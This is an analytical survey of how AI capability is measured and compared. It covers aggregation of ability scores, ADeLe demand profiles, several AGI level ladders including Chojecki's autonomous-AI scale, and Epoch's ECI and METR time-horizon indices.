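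The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that this richer information helps much in choosing between theories. For AI, its usefulness depends on whether benchmarks can supply it. Okasha also concedes that solving Arrow's problem this way brings back Kuhn's. Once the scores contain enough information, many rules are acceptable, and Arrow's conditions don't single one out. The arithmetic and geometric means can both be acceptable and still rank A and B differently.

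### Abilities on different kinds of scale

Measures of AI also use different types of scale. A time horizon has a true zero, while judges who compare essays may establish only which is better. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that extends Arrow's negative result to such mixtures. An evaluator could reduce every measure to a ranking, which discards information, or choose an arbitrary way to turn rankings into numbers, such as counting how many others each system beats.

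Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurements can be combined. A shop, for example, can add the cost of apples sold by the kilogram to the cost of milk sold by the litre. If it starts weighing apples in pounds, it adjusts the price per unit and the total stays the same. An evaluator can likewise set an exchange rate between a time horizon and an essay grade, and adjust it when the units change. This makes an overall ranking possible, but Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular exchange rate, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept.

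Evaluators could avoid this problem by grading every ability in the same terms from the start. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes this as a way around Okasha's result. Boyer Kassem (2026) continues that debate in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. If "good" means the same thing for simplicity as for accuracy, an evaluator can meaningfully compare one theory's worst grade with another's, even without knowing the distance between grades.

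### Reporting a profile

An evaluator can also use common grades without combining them into one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each test question on 18 scales according to what it demands. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. A separate number shows how hard it is to guess the answer.

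Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three sample questions per level. For example, in one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. But those five were among the paper's authors, so outsiders might read the guides differently.

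To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues anchored them to human performance. Each step up should mean that about ten times fewer people can answer the question, so roughly everyone can answer at level 1, one person in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues used the factor of ten as a rule of thumb and did not test large samples of people, so level 4 in logic may not be as rare as level 4 in chemistry. They also treat the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. The anchors support at most equal steps between levels. Going from level 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 both double the level, but the first makes people who can answer ten times rarer and the second makes them a hundred times rarer.

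They measure a system's ability on the same scale. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for example, they take the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, plot the system's success rate at each level of demand for that knowledge, and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of these questions correctly. If the test had contained many more questions at level 5, the model could have answered fewer than 40% correctly, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change its ability either.

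A profile of separate abilities can explain a failure that an average would hide. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a question that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level is 2.25 and the question's average requirement is only 1.25, but the system will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the system is at level 2.

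Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict success by training a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models. They scored each statistical model by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared these statistical models with two programs that made predictions from the text of the question, one a finetuned language model and the other a simpler program that used only the average meaning of the words.

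| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Finetuned language model | Average word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had the clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. But prediction there was weaker for models that reason step by step, with a score of only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, and developers have since made such models much stronger. Six of the 18 ability scales alone predicted about as well as the full set, so the results don't show that a profile needs all 18.

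The test questions are also out of date. In 2025 there were already too few at level 5 to challenge the best models. Zhou and colleagues suggest a second guide for levels 5 to 10. Comparison with the human population stops working at level 11, which would correspond to one person in ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

The ADeLe Team also uses the ratings to check whether the questions in benchmarks test what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Nine of the 14 benchmarks it analyzed scored 0% on this match. An average over such benchmarks mixes abilities in proportions that nobody chose. Abilities can correlate perfectly while growing at very different rates, so models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged profiles. The team goes too far in calling these two claims inconsistent.

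### What is lost without a single number

Separate scores for 18 abilities seldom show which of two systems is more capable overall. If the abilities were independent, one of two random systems would score higher on all 18 only once in 131,072 cases. Even if every two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen only about one time in ten. A forecaster would also have 18 curves to extend, and if some steepened while others flattened, they could not tell whether AI progress as a whole had sped up.

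Regulators could set thresholds on a profile, but they would still be combining abilities. If a rule applies to models above level 5 in both natural science and logical reasoning, coverage depends on a model's weaker ability, as it would with a threshold on the minimum score. If being above level 5 in either one is enough, coverage depends on the stronger ability. The two rules would cover different models, so the regulator has to know whether a dangerous task needs both abilities or only one.

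People also want overall comparisons for their own sake. Hedden and Nebel note that we sometimes discuss countries' elections and civil liberties separately, but often want to know which country is more democratic overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat "healthy" the same way, since whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on how healthy each is in several respects. "Intelligent" is the same kind of word, and if we refused to combine abilities, most comparisons of intelligence would have no answer.

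Choosing a set of tasks turns a profile of abilities into a single number. An employer could rate a sample of the firm's own work, predict how often each model would succeed at it and compare the totals. In the imaginary office, A would score higher if each job needed one ability, and B would score higher if each job needed both. Such a number ranks the systems only for that employer. A number for intelligence in general requires a set of tasks and weights that everyone accepts. Legg and Hutter tried to derive such a set from the simplicity of environments, but their attempt ran into the same dispute over weights.

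## Ladders of named levels for AI

A ladder of named levels has a minimum for each level, and any system that meets the minimum has reached that level, so the ladder doesn't need a weight for every ability. This suits regulators who want to attach a duty to a level, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer on whether a machine is an AGI. The authors still have to decide which tasks count and which people a machine must match, and the five main ladders since 2023 differ on these choices.

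### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues sort AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

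| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
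| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that language models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they placed the models at level 1. METR describes the same placement. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and kept the 2023 judgement.

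The level depends on what a system can do, not on how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. DALL-E 2, an image generator, counts as Expert because it can draw better than most people, even though most of its users couldn't write the instructions needed to get such pictures. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, in six steps from "no AI" to "AI as an agent". Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. For example, the owner of a fully self-driving car may still want to drive for pleasure.

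The lowest levels of the ladder use different criteria from the higher ones. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person, so performance alone would put it at level 5 for narrow systems. It is at level 0 because Morris and colleagues don't count it as AI. Level 1 is defined by comparison with unskilled people, and the higher levels by comparison with skilled ones. Morris and colleagues also didn't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expected the figure to be very high but below 100%, and left the choice of tasks to a future benchmark that testers would keep adding to. Until someone settles the figure and the tasks, two careful people can place the same model at different levels.

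### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI progress. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists the levels. Level 1 covers the chatbots of the time. Level 2 systems, called "Reasoners", can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3 systems are agents that take actions, level 4 systems help with invention, and level 5 systems do the work of an entire organisation. Executives reportedly told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2.

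Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the list, and Goldman couldn't tell whether AGI would arrive at level 4, at level 5 or later. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which suggests that it belongs at one of the higher levels. But a system that does the work of a whole organisation exceeds any single person, so the top of this ladder may be well above human level.

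The stages rank systems only if reaching one means having reached all the earlier ones, and their descriptions don't guarantee this. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps scientists invent things but can't hold a conversation, so it fits level 4 without meeting level 1. Many organisations run well without employing anyone with a doctorate, so a group of modest AI agents might do an organisation's work without reaching level 2. DeepMind's levels avoid this problem because a system in the top 10% on a task is also in the top half.

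A defender could reply that the stages describe the order in which OpenAI expected to build these systems. That order has held up fairly well so far. Models that reason step by step followed the chatbots, and OpenAI's coding agents later took over part of the company's own research. This makes the list a reasonable forecast of one company's products, but not a scale for placing any system.

### A score against a well-educated adult

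Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests, and give each 10 points, so 100% means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. They did this deliberately, to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles.

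| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

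Each domain has its own parts. The 10 points for storing memories cover tasks such as recalling the next day what someone said about a draft novel, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned none of them. Both models got 3 points for speed because they read, write and calculate quickly but are slow at, or can't do, the tests that involve images, sound or moving a pointer.

Hendrycks and colleagues call equal weighting one of many reasonable choices and warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. The type of average matters as much as the weighting. With a geometric mean, both models would score zero overall because they score zero on memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averages.

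A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, not merely someone with a degree. A graduate who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would lose 2 points for calculus and 1 for rhythm. The paper describes tasks instead of providing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system on them with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train models on the test, but graders can disagree, so the 57% is partly a judgement.

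Hendrycks and colleagues also give less credit for some of what a well-equipped system can do. Developers often put a whole project's documents into a model's working memory to make up for its lack of long-term memory, and let it search the web to make up for its unreliable recall. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They are expensive, and they may fail on work that builds up over weeks. But if capability means what a properly equipped system can do, it includes what these workarounds achieve for as long as they work.

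### Profiles instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately.

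They propose to test a system on many tasks for each faculty and to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. They don't combine the results into a total or name any levels, but they single out three patterns. A system below the median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each one. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

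Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users get the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They accept the awkward consequence that a model counts as more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, although we wouldn't normally say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems. They think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. They also think earlier frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their proposal would provide those comparisons, but it would require testing a large sample of people on every task.

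### A scale for autonomous AI

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) adapts the idea to AI agents. It scores each agent from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, the accuracy of its stated probabilities, and economic output relative to cost. A weighted geometric mean of the scores gives an index. An agent's level depends on gates, which are minimum requirements it must meet simultaneously.

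The gates also depend on a rate of self-improvement, κ (kappa), which is the rise in the index per unit of resources the agent uses. An agent that uses 10 units to raise its index from 0.50 to 0.52 has a κ of 0.002.

| Level | Main gates |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | Follows a script and fails when its surroundings change slightly |
| AAI-1, agent built on a language model | Autonomy of 0.5 on limited tasks; planning of 0.3; at least three tools |
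| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Improves itself in one domain for seven days running; keeps 80% of its performance for seven days without human repairs |
| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | Improves itself in several domains at a set minimum rate; planning of 0.7; finds and installs a new kind of tool that demonstrably helps it |
| AAI-4, full AGI | Matches human professionals in every family of tasks; planning of 0.9; costs that compete with expert teams |
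| AAI-5, superintelligence | Beats teams of experts by a clear statistical margin in at least 95% of task families |

The main advantage of the gates over a total is that a high score on one axis can't make up for a low score on another. The index is less useful because it is a geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero. Levels 0 and 1 both require a self-revision score of 0, so a simple script and a language-model agent both get an index of 0.

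Chojecki placed no real system on the scale. The paper's simulation uses invented numbers, and its benchmark exists only as a specification. The meanings of the labels also vary between papers. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) restates the scale and describes AAI-4, "AGI", as sustained self-improvement across diverse tests, which is close to what Chojecki requires of a "baby AGI".

### Whether a baby AGI must become superintelligent

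Chojecki offers a proof that an agent at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 after spending a finite amount of resources, and so in finite time. The proof has six conditions:

1. The rate of self-improvement keeps climbing towards its maximum, and quickly enough.
2. The agent never spends resources more slowly than some fixed rate.
3. While any axis is below the threshold for the next level, it rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
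4. The agent continues to pass the tests of maintaining itself and extending itself with new tools.
5. It continues to add tools and revise itself at some positive rate.
6. While its margin over human experts in any family of tasks is below the superhuman threshold, the margin grows by at least a fixed amount per unit.

Most of the conclusion follows from the third and sixth conditions, which come close to assuming it. If an agent has a planning score of 0.7, needs 0.9, and gains at least 0.001 per unit of resources, it will reach 0.9 within 200 units. If it trails the experts by 3 on the standardised margin, needs to lead by 2, and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it will reach that lead within 500 units. The same arithmetic would prove that a student will become the best in the world in every subject, if we assume they improve by at least a fixed amount in each subject every week until they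 do. These steps don't use the agent's ability to improve itself.

The first condition adds a requirement where the index itself has to rise, but no agent can meet it as Chojecki states it. It requires dκ̄/dR ≥ a(1 − κ̄)^β for all later R, where R is the resources spent, κ̄ is κ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a is positive, and β is between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is positive, so κ can never fall. An agent with an index of 0.7 that was gaining 0.001 per unit would therefore keep gaining at least that much and pass 1 after 300 units, but the index can't exceed 1. Integrating the inequality gives another contradiction. With a = 0.1, β = 0.5 and a starting κ̄ of 0.5, κ̄ reaches 1 after about 14 units, and on Chojecki's rescaling a value of 1 means infinitely fast improvement.

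Requiring the condition only until the agent reaches AAI-5 would fix this, but two of the AAI-5 gates would still lack a proof. One gate requires self-improvement to hold steady or speed up in at least 80% of task families, while the first condition concerns only the overall index. The other requires an innovation score of at least 0.8, while the fifth condition requires only a positive rate, so an agent that produced one new tool every ten years would satisfy it.

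Chojecki presents the theorem as conditional, so its relevance to real systems depends on whether they meet the third condition. Uneven progress is a reason to doubt that they do. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 but failed most of HumanSightBench's counting questions. An ability that no developer is paying to improve may hardly change.

### One system on several ladders

The ladders disagree about the same systems. In the table, the last column is an inference from each ladder's wording, not a published verdict.

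| Ladder | Published placements | What its criteria imply for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | Chatbots of 2023: Emerging, level 1 of 5 | Emerging or higher, depending on which tasks count |
| OpenAI's stages | OpenAI in July 2024: level 1 of 5, close to level 2 | Level 3, arguably level 4 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% | Probably above 57% |
| DeepMind's cognitive profiles | None | Possibly below the median in perception |
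| Chojecki's scale | None | Probably AAI-1; AAI-2 would take at least a week of testing |

Astra's place on OpenAI's ladder looks high because the stages describe the most impressive thing a system can do. AI systems now produce new results in research mathematics, which fits "helping with invention". Astra's likely profile on DeepMind's ten faculties looks much worse because one weak faculty is enough to put a system in the lowest of the three patterns. Both placements are correct. A company that wants help with a proof can use OpenAI's ladder, but one that wants to hand over a whole job, including the visual parts, should use DeepMind's profile.

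### Which people, and which tasks

A system's percentile on these ladders depends on the group it is compared with. Take 1,000 adults who finished secondary school, 200 of whom can program. Suppose a system programs better than the 800 who can't and 40 of the 200 who can. It outperforms 84% of the adults, so Burnell and colleagues would place it far above the median. It outperforms only 20% of the programmers, so Morris and colleagues wouldn't call it Competent. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

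A firm that might replace its programmers needs to compare a system with skilled adults in that job, while the wider sample shows how the system compares with people in general. But the comparison with skilled adults becomes very demanding when it covers most tasks. Hardly anybody is as good as the median translator, accountant and programmer, so a Competent AGI would outdo almost every individual. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this by using one well-educated person as their standard, rather than the combined skills of all well-educated people.

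A system's percentile can also change because the human comparison group changes. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in that group may use tools, including AI. They suggest that comparing a self-driving car with drivers who have no modern safety aids would be uninformative. If people may use AI tools, a given system's percentile will fall as the tools improve.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the reference point. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by evolution, and argues that there is no reason for the best machines to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks that people can't do. This removes the need for human percentiles, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

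### Cut-offs

A cut-off can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose the first release of a model is at the 40th percentile on every task, and each later release gains five percentile points. The third release reaches the 50th percentile and is labelled Competent, which looks like a breakthrough. The next eight releases make the same gains, but the label changes only with the last of them, at the 90th percentile.

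AI models' uneven abilities make it even harder to say when AGI has arrived. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang some months before *A Definition of AGI*, says there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because capabilities won't all emerge at once. It recommends basing policy on three dangerous capabilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI could threaten national security without qualifying as AGI, for example because it can't fold clothes.

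Any rule needs a cut-off. A voting age of eighteen works well enough, even though nobody's judgement suddenly improves on that birthday. Cut-offs do little harm if developers also publish the underlying measurements, and Morris and colleagues ask for documentation that shows a model's mixture of levels. Chojecki suggests a continuous score for progress between gates. The argument for tracking specific capabilities is stronger where safety is at stake, because a regulator who waits for a general label may act long after a dangerous ability has appeared.

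### Who awards the level

OpenAI wrote its own ladder and, at a staff meeting, placed itself on the verge of level 2. Goldman suspects that this position was convenient, since it suggested that the company was neither falling behind nor racing ahead. Declaring AGI would have larger consequences. Under the terms Goldman describes, OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover such a system. The people who would declare AGI therefore had a financial interest in the declaration. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

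Laboratories have a stake in how levels are defined, but they can still write good definitions and often know their systems best. Someone else should judge whether a system meets the definition. Burnell and colleagues, who themselves work for a developer, want testers to keep the tasks secret and independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. None of the ladders described here has yet been tested and audited this way.

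### Whether AGI has already arrived

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the leading language models were already AGIs, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough without reliable performance. They also showed that part of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI. On their scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI is Emerging, while the AGI defined in OpenAI's charter is Exceptional, three levels higher.

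The dispute was still open in 2026. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, addresses a common claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper groups definitions by what they count as achieving AGI and scores an example from each group on five criteria. These are whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, and whether the definition requires breadth, takes a clear position on autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

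| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position in a structured space (DeepMind's levels) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a human ability profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
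| Efficiency in learning skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that AGI has no useful shared definition, scores low on the first criterion and gets no score on the others. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the scores. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

The claim that AGI has arrived holds only under the first definition, and only if everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on evidence about replacing workers. The answer is Emerging on DeepMind's levels and no under the last two definitions. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, but they require matching such an adult across the whole profile, not outperforming one on many separate tasks.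 Aguilera Briones concludes that the claim isn't necessarily false, but that nobody can judge it until its supporters say which definition they mean.

A single author chose the definitions and gave all the scores, and the paper calls for independent scorers. The high mark for testability in the fourth row seems generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. The main conclusion doesn't depend on these marks. An older survey of experts, cited in the paper, shows how much the wording matters. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the forecast for full automation of labour didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116.

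Some of the evidence that AGI has not arrived is also out of date. In applying Chollet's definition, Aguilera Briones relies on the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, which solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. Models have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and its successor. But the ARC Prize Foundation still declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, so a high score on Chollet's tests doesn't settle the matter either. The other negative verdict relied largely on GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory, and as of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed no score for any later model.

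## Numerical indices of AI capability

Placing a system on a ladder of levels takes a person's judgement about whether it meets each requirement, whereas an index can be calculated from test results alone, which exist for almost every new model. Two indices dominate the debate about how fast AI is improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. On a chart, the ECI climbs fairly steadily while time horizons curve sharply upwards, although both are calculated with nearly the same mathematics.

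### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Counting correct answers ranks students fairly only if they all sit the same exam. Item response theory, which psychologists use to test people, removes this restriction by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together on one scale. Someone who answers five hard questions can therefore rank above someone who answers eight easy ones. Elo ratings in chess use almost the same formula, with opponents in place of questions.

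Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI, with models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, or how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

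On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If the steepness were 3, the same scores would put them only 1 unit apart, because on a steeper benchmark a small difference in capability has a larger effect on the score.

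The method can also compare models that have taken different sets of benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, both with a steepness of 1. The hard benchmark is then 2 units more difficult than the easy one. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its ability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 3 units above A's ability. The formula predicts that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

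Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses whose predicted scores come closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, and they left out models with three or fewer scores.

The scores don't determine a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.65. Epoch AI later changed the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5, and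 the ECI is at best an interval scale.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's Epoch AI newsletter, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would have risen 17 or 18 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.

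Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score of a model with a given ECI. If the curve is steep, a small rise in ECI takes models from failing the benchmark to saturating it, while a benchmark with a shallow curve separates models over a wide range. These curves translate an ECI of 174 into expected scores on the benchmarks, but not on tasks outside them.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the index treats a rise from 50% to 60% on a test as equal to a rise from 88% to 98%. With a steepness of 1, the ECI's formula counts the first as 0.4 units and the second as 1.9. If Artificial Analysis replaces a saturated test with a harder one, every model's average falls although no model has become worse, and older models must be retested before they can be compared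 with new ones. The ECI can add a new benchmark as long as enough models have been tested on both it and the old ones.

For many purposes, the choice between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index hardly matters. *Frontier Lag* audits how far the models in academic studies of AI trail the best ones available. Two of its main findings kept their direction when it used the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI, although that index covered only 55% of the papers. This is what one would expect if the two indices put models in roughly the same order, but it doesn't show how big the gaps between models are.

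### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon as an index of AI capability, measured in familiar units of time. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested.

To measure a new model's horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt each task six times. It fits a logistic curve to the AI's results against the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

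Suppose a model has even odds of success on tasks that take people two hours, and its odds halve each time task length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 2 (33%) on four-hour tasks, 2 to 1 (67%) on one-hour tasks, and 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

The curve has the same form as the ECI's, but METR measures the difficulty of each task by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from how well models do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of METR's chart, compares METR's method with the Lexile Framework, which similarly ties reading ability to an outside measure. It also points out that Epoch AI, by giving up an outside measure, can combine many benchmarks that nobody has timed people on.

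METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because they can be split among a thousand workers. Success also varies among tasks near the horizon, so a model doesn't always solve half of them and always fail the rest. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

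Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists estimates that METR made in the first months of 2026, with their ranges.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
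| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that one model may actually lead on both measures. If not, which model is better depends on whether the user can tolerate failure half the time.

### When the tasks run out

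METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours from the set of tasks it used is unreliable.

The set has few tasks long enough for such a model to fail. If a model succeeds at 67% of eight-hour tasks and the set has nothing longer, its 50% horizon depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, the horizon is 16 hours. If they fall by only a fifth with each doubling, it is about 69 hours. The only evidence for choosing between these rates comes from shorter tasks, and it is weak.

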